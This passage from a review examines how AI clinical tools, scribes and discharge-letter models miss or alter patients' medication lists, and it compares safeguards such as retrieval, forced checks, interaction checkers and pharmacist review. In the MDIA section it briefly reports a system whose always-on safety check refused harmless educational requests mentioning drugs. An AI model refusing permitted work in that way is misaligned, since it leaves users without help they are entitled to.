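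Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool prescribed fewer inappropriate medications, but their main results don't show how many of the inappropriate ones conflicted with something the patient already took. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green signal from the tool for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. A clinician might take the green signal to mean that the new drug is safe with the patient's other medicines, even if the model never received a list of them.

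History-taking errors fell by 32%, the largest improvement in the study. Taking a history includes asking about current medicines, so this improvement could help prevent missing medicine lists. But Penda had relaxed the red alerts for gaps in the history after they appeared too often. It also stopped the tool from asking for history that its clinics don't routinely collect. These changes gave clinicians less reason to ignore the alerts, but could also have removed a reminder to ask about medicines where clinicians didn't usually ask about them.

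The tool had no clear effect on treatment until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, errors were 17% less common in history-taking and 14% less common in ordering tests with the tool, but only 4% less common in treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. Early on, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

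Like the review, this study is weak evidence about patients with long medication lists, because the median age was about 21 and the researchers left out visits in Penda's blood pressure programme, whose patients are especially likely to take long-term medicines. OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model that the tool used, funded the study, selected the physician raters and employed several of the authors.

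### Clinical search tools

Many doctors consult an AI tool outside the patient's record. OpenEvidence is among the most popular, and the company claims that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. In September 2026, the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* publicized a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues tested OpenEvidence with questions about drug treatment. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarized research that didn't apply.

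Neither mistake is a medication omission, and a few examples can't give an error rate. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group of medical librarians in Wisconsin, describes errors in summarizing sources as a largely overlooked problem. Such an error can be hard to spot because the source is real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't check whether the references supported the answers. A real trial of levofloxacin would be a poor basis for treating the man on warfarin if the trial had excluded everyone on blood thinners.

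Comparisons of clinical tools with general chatbots have produced conflicting results. In NOHARM, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. But in a study from NYU Langone Health, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool did worse than general models on three sets of clinical questions (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" flaws in their methods (AusDoc, *‘Irredeemable flaws’*). Doximity, which has its own clinical AI, has reported that general models often get doses wrong and that its dose-checking tool does better (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). Doximity has a commercial interest in that result, which concerns doses rather than interactions.

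Medication omissions depend more on whether the tool can read the patient's chart. A doctor who uses a separate search tool has to type in the medication list, and may include only the drugs that seem relevant. In December 2026, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence was offering its chart-connected version free to any US practice. Patients can also connect their own records to ChatGPT. Such connections could prevent many missing lists, but they would also make the answer depend more on whether the chart is correct.

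### How AI-written notes can change the medication list

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. If the draft names the wrong drug, the patient may not be harmed that day, because the pharmacy works from the prescription and not the note. The patient could be harmed later if someone relies on the note.

Suppose a doctor prescribes amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat and the scribe writes "amlodipine", a blood pressure drug with a similar name. A year later the patient has pneumonia, and a model given the notes recommends levofloxacin. Levofloxacin and amiodarone can both lengthen the QT interval, but the notes don't mention amiodarone. Even a model that accounted for every drug in its input and every interaction between them could put the patient at risk. An interaction checker connected to the pharmacy's records might catch the problem, but one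 using a list copied from the notes would not.

A scribe can also leave a drug out or add one that the patient doesn't take. Medication reconciliation may correct such errors, but only if someone compares the note with another source. If that source repeats the scribe's mistake, the comparison will seem to confirm it.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI scribes record the wrong drugs. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave companies two simulated recordings of conversations between health professionals and patients, and medical evaluators checked the notes the scribes produced. Of the 20 systems the agency approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen left out key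 details about the patient's mental health for at least one of the recordings.

The 60% figure is the share of systems that put a wrong drug in at least one note. If each system produced one note per recording, 12 to 24 of the 40 notes (30% to 60%) contained a wrong drug. That range may not apply to ordinary consultations. Every system processed the same recordings, so one drug name that was hard to make out could explain all 12 failures. On the other hand, the companies produced the notes unsupervised and could have run the recordings several times, so the systems may do worse in everyday use.

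Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score in the purchasing process and had no minimum, so a system could get zero for accuracy and still be approved. The provincial minister Stephen Crawford responded that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the systems didn't require doctors to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

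A doctor who reviews the note straight after the appointment will probably remember prescribing amiodarone, but one who reviews it at the end of a long day may think "amlodipine" is right, since many heart patients take it.

Older research gives some idea of how much such notes leave out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on mock primary care consultations. Doctors used a review platform called CREOLA to compare 450 notes with the transcripts, and found that GPT-4 omitted 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45%). They judged 286 of the omissions major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

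The 3.45% figure understates the problem because the total includes every sentence in the conversation, whether or not it belonged in a note. On average, each note had 3.8 omissions, of which 0.64 were major, or almost two major omissions for every three notes. The totals don't show how many omissions involved medicines.

Those averages cover 18 different set-ups, some much worse than others. In one series of tests, better prompts cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. However, the researchers, who were developing a note-writing product, refined the prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement. Even in a fair test, finding no major omissions in 25 notes would not rule out their occurring in one note in ten. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so these figures are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

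### Medicines that disappear at discharge

Patients leaving hospital need to know which medicines to stop, keep and start. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small open model to write these instructions from hospital records in MIMIC-IV. One version used a 21-word prompt, and the other used a 587-word prompt that covered structure, tone and safety. Both were research models that no hospital was using.

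In one case, the hospital doctor had changed several of the patient's medicines:

- a lower dose of amlodipine
- no more hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic
- metoprolol instead of atenolol
- warfarin, plus injections of the blood thinner Lovenox (enoxaparin) until the warfarin reached a therapeutic level

The model with the short prompt left out all of this. A patient with only its instructions would probably keep taking the old tablets at the old doses, and would get no explanation of how any new prescriptions fitted with their other medicines.

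The instructions from the model with the long prompt included metoprolol and both blood thinners, Lovenox and warfarin, but omitted that the patient should stop atenolol. Metoprolol and atenolol are both beta blockers, which slow the heart, and a patient who took both could develop a dangerously slow pulse. The instructions, as quoted in the paper, also have the patient continue both blood thinners but don't specify when to stop Lovenox.

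The same model told another patient, who had vertigo, that the hospital had started Valium (diazepam), which the doctor's instructions didn't mention. If the patient wasn't taking Valium but it appeared on their medication list, a later doctor might withhold an opioid the patient needed, to avoid combining two sedating drugs.

Alqahtani and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate dangerous errors, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. Two physicians also rated 40 pairs of instructions without knowing which model had written which. They judged 34 of the short-prompt model's 40 instructions unsafe, but only two of the long-prompt model's. On an automated measure of similarity to the doctors' text, the two models averaged 79% and 87%. A hospital that used such a score to monitor its discharge letters could miss most of the difference in safety.

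### Whether a missed interaction has injured anyone

None of these studies or audits establishes that a patient was harmed because a model missed a drug interaction, and none reports a specific allegation of such harm. They do establish that tools in real clinics have given harmful advice about medicines and that clinicians have sometimes followed it. The lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that no patient has been injured.

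Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful recommendations in the review of 1,469 consultations and found no adverse outcomes. But if harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 consultations and none of those patients came to harm, the true risk of harm could still be about 5%. Penda's records might also miss patients who became ill and went to a different hospital.

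In the later study, Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. That doesn't cover warnings the tool should have given but didn't, although Penda also looked for alerts that had failed to prevent harm. When called eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls, and eight days may be too short for some interactions to cause symptoms.

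Linking an injury to a model would be difficult even with good follow-up. Suppose the man on warfarin takes levofloxacin and arrives at a hospital a week later with a serious bleed. The doctors there would probably recognize the interaction, treat him and record the bleed as a side effect of his medicines. They would have little reason to ask whether he or his doctor had consulted a chatbot.

To show that a model contributed to the patient's bleed, an investigator would need the original question and answer, proof that someone followed the advice, and evidence that a warning would have changed the treatment. The investigator would also need to know whether the model's input mentioned the warfarin. Without those records, a lawsuit or news report about the bleed would remain an allegation. Models could therefore contribute to many such injuries before anyone documented one.

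## Trials of safeguards

Hospitals and developers can add safeguards without waiting for a documented injury. If the model doesn't have the patient's medicine list, they can connect it to the patient's record. If it has the list but overlooks it, they can force a check of every drug. If it lacks information about a drug, they can give it a reference source, and if it leaves out a warning, software or a person can add it. The most useful studies run the same task with and without the safeguard. Few of them count drug interactions separately, and most test whether a model or pharmacist can find errors in an existing prescription, not whether the safeguard makes a model's own recommendations safer.

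### Supplying the list from the record

The direct remedy for a missing medication list is to send it to the model automatically. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, has connected OpenEvidence to its patient records. According to *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* in Becker's Hospital Review, the tool links published research to a patient's medications, allergies, past procedures and other illnesses. Seugling reports the company's claim that more than 60% of queries there now use information from the chart. The December 2026 announcement that gives this figure includes no data on accuracy or patient outcomes.

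Evidence about the version for patients is just as limited. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health on triage (judging how urgently someone needs care), but the team lists medication safety as future work.

A good trial would ask a model the same questions with and without the medication list. The closest result so far is from RxEval, where removing the whole patient profile lowered GPT-5 Mini's score by 8.4 points.

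An AI tool connected to a patient's record may still not receive the medication list. When a record is too long to send to the model in full, software often searches it for passages that resemble the question. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organizing records for AI, points out that a lab result may share no wording with the drug whose safety it changes. A search for "pneumonia" and "cough" could miss "warfarin 5 mg". The model may still write a coherent answer from a partial record, so the doctor has no sign that anything is missing. It would be safer to send the full medication list with every question.

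### Making the model check each drug

A model can overlook a patient's medicine or allergy list even when it has been given the list. In RxEval, repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of 137 errors. A stricter safeguard makes the model check each existing drug for conflicts before it recommends anything.

In a July 2025 study, Wu and colleagues gave four cases of patients with several chronic illnesses to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Small, and compared three set-ups. In the direct set-up, the model played a general practitioner and proposed a plan immediately. In the stepwise set-up, it first set treatment goals, matched the existing medicines to them and listed any conflicts. In the team set-up, it took the same steps, then called in copies of itself that played specialists.

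The stepwise set-up worked well for the woman on warfarin whose doctor had prescribed sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim. With the direct set-up, all four models kept both drugs and specified no change in dose. With the stepwise set-up, all four replaced the prescribed antibiotic with nitrofurantoin, which the researchers accepted as a suitable alternative.

Another patient was a 70-year-old man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and a new irregular heartbeat. His original five drugs did not interact with one another, so any interactions in the new plan came from the model's changes.

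| Set-up | Interactions added, all four models | Plans with a drug unsafe for his illnesses | Drugs in each plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 | 4 of 4 | 7 or 8 |
| Stepwise | 3 | 1 of 4 | 5 or 6 |
| Team | 2 | 0 of 4 | 5 or 6 |

The extra steps didn't always help. A 73-year-old man with a recent heart stent needed urgent surgery, and the right plan was to stop the blood thinner clopidogrel five days beforehand. All four models recommended this in the direct set-up, but only two did so in the stepwise set-up and three in the team set-up. In the remaining case, aspirin had given a 76-year-old woman an ulcer, and the preferred solution was to replace it with clopidogrel. Only Qwen2.5 recommended this, and only in the stepwise and team set-ups. These results show that a forced check can remove an interaction, but they come from four cases and old models, so they can't establish how often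 it would do so.

Developers also have to decide when the check should run. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system from their company, TietAI, that checks drugs against the patient's condition before it writes documents such as discharge handouts. Running the check on every task lowered the system's score on 50 sampled test cases by 13.8 percentage points, because the system refused harmless educational requests that mentioned a drug. They went back to running it only when the output would include instructions on what to take. Their list of dangerous combinations is short and mostly pairs drugs with illnesses, so the result gives little evidence of how well such a check finds drug interactions.

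### Looking the drugs up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but its benefit depends first on the source. In *LABEL*, small open models used a contraindication as well as a drug's benefits when the retrieved passage included it. But Wikipedia and research abstracts together contained only 16% of the contraindications, compared with 29% of the benefits. Retrieving from official FDA labels instead for safety questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label included the relevant fact.

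Weaker models seem to gain the most from added drug information. In *DrugRAG* (2025), Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues added up to 200 words of it to each of 141 practice questions for the US pharmacist exam. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46% to 67%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 75% to 84%, but the added text corrected 28 of its answers and made 15 correct ones wrong, so the gain could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 92% without help, and the researchers didn't test it with retrieval. OpenAI's o3, which scored 89% by itself, picked the search terms for every question, so some of the improvement may have come from its hints.

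The amount of text the model gets also matters. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a prescription review into separate checks, such as dose, allergies and interactions, and looks up the relevant rule for each. They compared it with two simpler set-ups on more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions.

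| Reference material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Each drug's whole leaflet | 58% | 76% |
| Only the rule needed for each check | 79% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these prescriptions to break rules in the leaflets. Real prescriptions would be harder to check because the leaflets would not always contain the answer.

Retrieval may reduce errors about interactions less than errors about other facts. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-14B review 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, with and without the drugs' leaflets in the prompt. The leaflets cut false statements about doses and uses from 26 to 2, but those about interactions only from 16 to 8. Most of those eight concerned prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the leaflets may overlap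 and the model may extrapolate. These errors are invented problems rather than missed ones, but they suggest that a model given the right leaflets can still combine them badly.

Ong and colleagues tested five models on 40 invented hospital cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors. Retrieval from drug monographs and hospital guidelines improved four of the models but not the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which handled 51% of the errors correctly without retrieval and 49% with it. The researchers suggest that irrelevant passages, or conflicts with what the model had already learned, may have cancelled out any benefit.

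*LABEL* argues that models fail on medication safety because their training text lacks the facts, not because they can't reason about risk. If so, good labels should fix most of the problem. The NHS medication reviews suggest otherwise, since Normand and colleagues classed 86% of the failures in them as contextual. Even if that share is too high, missing drug facts don't easily explain many of their examples. In one, the model already had the fact that naproxen interacts with methotrexate, but no label would have included the need to consult the patient's rheumatologist before stopping the methotrexate.

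The results differ partly because the researchers tested different models. *LABEL* used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which have many gaps in their knowledge for retrieval to fill, while the NHS model was much larger. In NOHARM, the four clinical tools that use retrieval had the lowest rates of severe error, which is some evidence that it helps. But those tools differ from general chatbots in other ways, so retrieval may not be the reason. Retrieval probably works well for catching rare or recent interactions but poorly for correcting bad plans. It could help the man with pneumonia, because levofloxacin's label mentions warfarin, but only if the model connects that sentence to the relevant entry in his record.

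### Passing the drugs to an interaction checker

An interaction checker compares the drug that the model proposes with the patient's existing medicines. It can therefore catch an interaction even if the model overlooks a medicine, such as warfarin, or lacks information about the interaction. But if the model writes the final answer after the check, it can still leave out the warning. To prevent that, the software has to add the warning itself.

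Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this design on real patients. For interactions, their system uses fixed database queries, and a model writes up the results. They ran it on the records and prescriptions of 100 hospital patients, with five kinds of check for each, and compared it with the hospital's 20-year-old rule-based software and a senior pharmacist working from memory. There were 37 real problems. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

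| Reviewer | Problems found, of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule-based software | 25 | 23 |
| Model with database queries | 26 | 9 |

The new system found only one more problem than the old software, but raised far fewer false alarms. The comparison is biased toward the new system because the answer key came from the same pharmacist's second review, which used the system's own database. Pharmacists also don't normally have to work from memory. The counts include problems with doses, uses and other matters as well as interactions, and the task was again to review prescriptions doctors had already written. None of these studies compares one model's own recommendations with and without a standard interaction checker.

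### Whether anyone would read the extra warnings

The main objection to automatic checks is that doctors already override most interaction alerts. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review, describes how more sensitive software often raises more false alarms, and clinicians stop paying attention. An ignored alert does that patient no extra harm, but it makes the doctor less likely to read the next one.

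*MARD* (2026), which describes a model trained to explain interactions, attributes the problem to the content of alerts rather than their number. An alert that mentions a "possible interaction" without the mechanism, the direction of the effect or the evidence gives a doctor nothing to act on. Results from *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* partly support this. At one hospital, 309 of the system's 310 alerts were technically correct, but the evaluators considered only 82 clinically useful. At the hospital where the researchers first validated the system, 76 of 88 alerts were useful. A system that suits one hospital may therefore annoy doctors at another.

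Checking only the pairs that include the newest drug would also reduce false alarms. Nine drugs form 36 pairs, of which eight include the newest one. At 95% specificity, checking all 36 would produce about 1.8 false alarms, while checking those eight would produce about 0.4. The narrower check would miss interactions among the older drugs, but those need a regular medication review anyway.

A model could also put the advice into its recommendation instead of showing a separate pop-up. A doctor who reads "levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours, with an INR test today and another in three days" has no alert to dismiss. The objection is therefore a strong argument against adding more pop-ups, but a weaker one against checking a model's proposal before anyone sees it. A trial still needs to test whether doctors would follow built-in advice more often than pop-ups.

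### Several models reviewing one another

A second model may identify a drug that the first missed or add a warning that the first left out. But it can't supply a medication list that is missing from the input both models receive, and two copies of the same model will tend to have the same knowledge gaps.

Wu and colleagues tested a team set-up in which the general practitioner assigned each conflict to the relevant specialists. The specialists debated for up to five rounds, and a mediator proposed a compromise if they still disagreed. Overall, the team did no better than a single model working stepwise. For the woman on warfarin, the single model had already solved the problem. The clearest gain came in the surgery case, where the Mistral team got 5.5 of the 6 required actions and Mistral alone got 3.

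The debates sometimes introduced wrong details. An earlier version merged separate plans from every specialist, which added unnecessary drugs and raised the risk of new conflicts. A reviewing model should therefore look for specific problems in one plan rather than write its own.

Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the study couldn't test whether different models catch each other's mistakes. NOHARM suggests a small benefit, since answers scored 2.6 points higher when another company's model reviewed them than when the same model did.

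### Review by a pharmacist

A pharmacist can in principle catch all four failures. A pharmacist can also phone the patient and discover a drug that isn't on the list, which a checker or a second model can't do.

Ong and colleagues tested pharmacists with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers ran the model without retrieval because it had done slightly better that way. The 40 cases covered 16 medical and surgical specialties and had a median of 13 medication orders each. They contained 91 errors, and an expert panel judged that 29 of these could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists, four of whom had only two to five years' experience, reviewed one set of seven or eight cases with the model's output and another set without it. They got credit for an error only if they identified the drug and proposed an acceptable action that posed no significant risk to the patient.

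| Reviewer | All errors | Serious errors | Precision | False alarms per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% | about 2.2 |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | about 44% | 52% | about 1.0 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% | 57% | about 1.0 |

The false-alarm figures are estimates based on the published precision and recall, and the 44% is calculated from the paper's report that the model improved detection of serious errors 1.5-fold. By these figures, the pharmacists benefited from the model's extra findings and filtered out most of its false alarms. But the differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and with only six pharmacists, a gain of 15 points could be due to chance.

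Pharmacists with the model did better on every kind of error, including interactions, except wrong doses. Their accuracy on wrong doses fell from 52% to 43%, perhaps because the model's mistakes about doses misled them. The study didn't include a rule-based checker, so it can't show whether one would have helped as much with interactions.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger gain in their crossover study. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the 213 prescriptions, 62 of which were inappropriate. They found 34 of these without the model and 61 with it. False alarms fell from nine to five, and the average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. The model alone found all 62 but raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these false alarms and accepted five, and they also rejected one genuine warning.

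None of this measures how well the system protects against medication omissions. The prescriptions had a median of two drugs, none contained a clinically significant interaction, and the system had no access to the patients' earlier medicines. The time saved may also carry a risk. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could stop looking closely at prescriptions the model hasn't flagged.

*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Katana AI, an LLM made for healthcare, pharmacists and ChatGPT detected interactions in the charts of 39 surgical inpatients. The patients had a median age of 70 and a total of 293 prescribed medicines. Katana AI flagged 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct according to the British National Formulary, a standard UK drug reference. The figure was 85.9% for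 pharmacists and substantially lower for ChatGPT. Katana AI took an average of 32 seconds, compared with 227 for the pharmacists.

The eight incorrect flags amount to about one false alarm for every five patients, which is low. But the 93.6% figure is precision, the share of flags that were correct. The published summary doesn't include sensitivity, the share of real interactions that the tool flagged. A tool that flagged only the ten best-known interactions on these charts, all correctly, would have 100% precision and could miss over a hundred others. The study also tested Katana AI and pharmacists separately, so it doesn't show how well a pharmacist would do with the tool.

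The timing of a review also matters, because the patient may already have had a bleed by the time a pharmacist sees the levofloxacin order a week later. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* describes a 2004 study of 109 pharmacist interventions at a US hospital, where reducing interactions depended mainly on when the pharmacists did their reviews.

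### The man on warfarin, with a model and a checker

A design that combines these safeguards could handle the man with pneumonia as follows:

1. Software sends the model his symptoms, allergy, kidney results and full medication list.
2. The model goes through the list and proposes levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours.
3. The software looks up levofloxacin with each drug on the list.
4. The checker returns the interaction with warfarin, and the software adds the warning and an INR test to the answer.
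5. A pharmacist reviews the plan before he gets the first tablet.

In the earlier example with invented rates, the patient got the warning 73% of the time. The model obtained his list in 95% of cases, and later steps caused the other failures. If the checker and the added warning worked perfectly, he would get the warning 95% of the time, missing it only when the model failed to obtain his list.

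| What the list shows | What the checker returns | What happens to him |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, which he takes | Interaction with warfarin | He gets levofloxacin and INR tests |
| No warfarin, because a separate clinic prescribes it | No interaction found | He gets no INR test and may bleed |
| Warfarin, which the hospital stopped two days ago | No interaction, if it checks only active drugs | He gets no warning, though the warfarin is still working |
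| Warfarin, though he switched to apixaban last year | Interaction with warfarin | He gets needless INR tests, and nobody checks the apixaban |

When the warfarin is missing from the medication list, the checker could make matters worse, because a doctor who sees "no interaction found" has less reason to ask the patient what else he takes. The system that Zhu and colleagues built reports when patient data that a rule needs are missing. This would help if the kidney results were missing, but it might not reveal an omitted drug, because the medication list would still look complete.

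The rest of the record may still contain clues to a missing medicine. A patient who has an INR test every month is probably taking warfarin, and one with an irregular heartbeat and no blood thinner on his list may be getting one elsewhere. Unlike a checker, a model could make these inferences, and developers could instruct it to look for medicines that the record implies. The NHS model failed a similar test with the diabetic woman whose record didn't mention her insulin. A pharmacist who noticed the monthly INR tests could phone the man and ask whether he takes warfarin.
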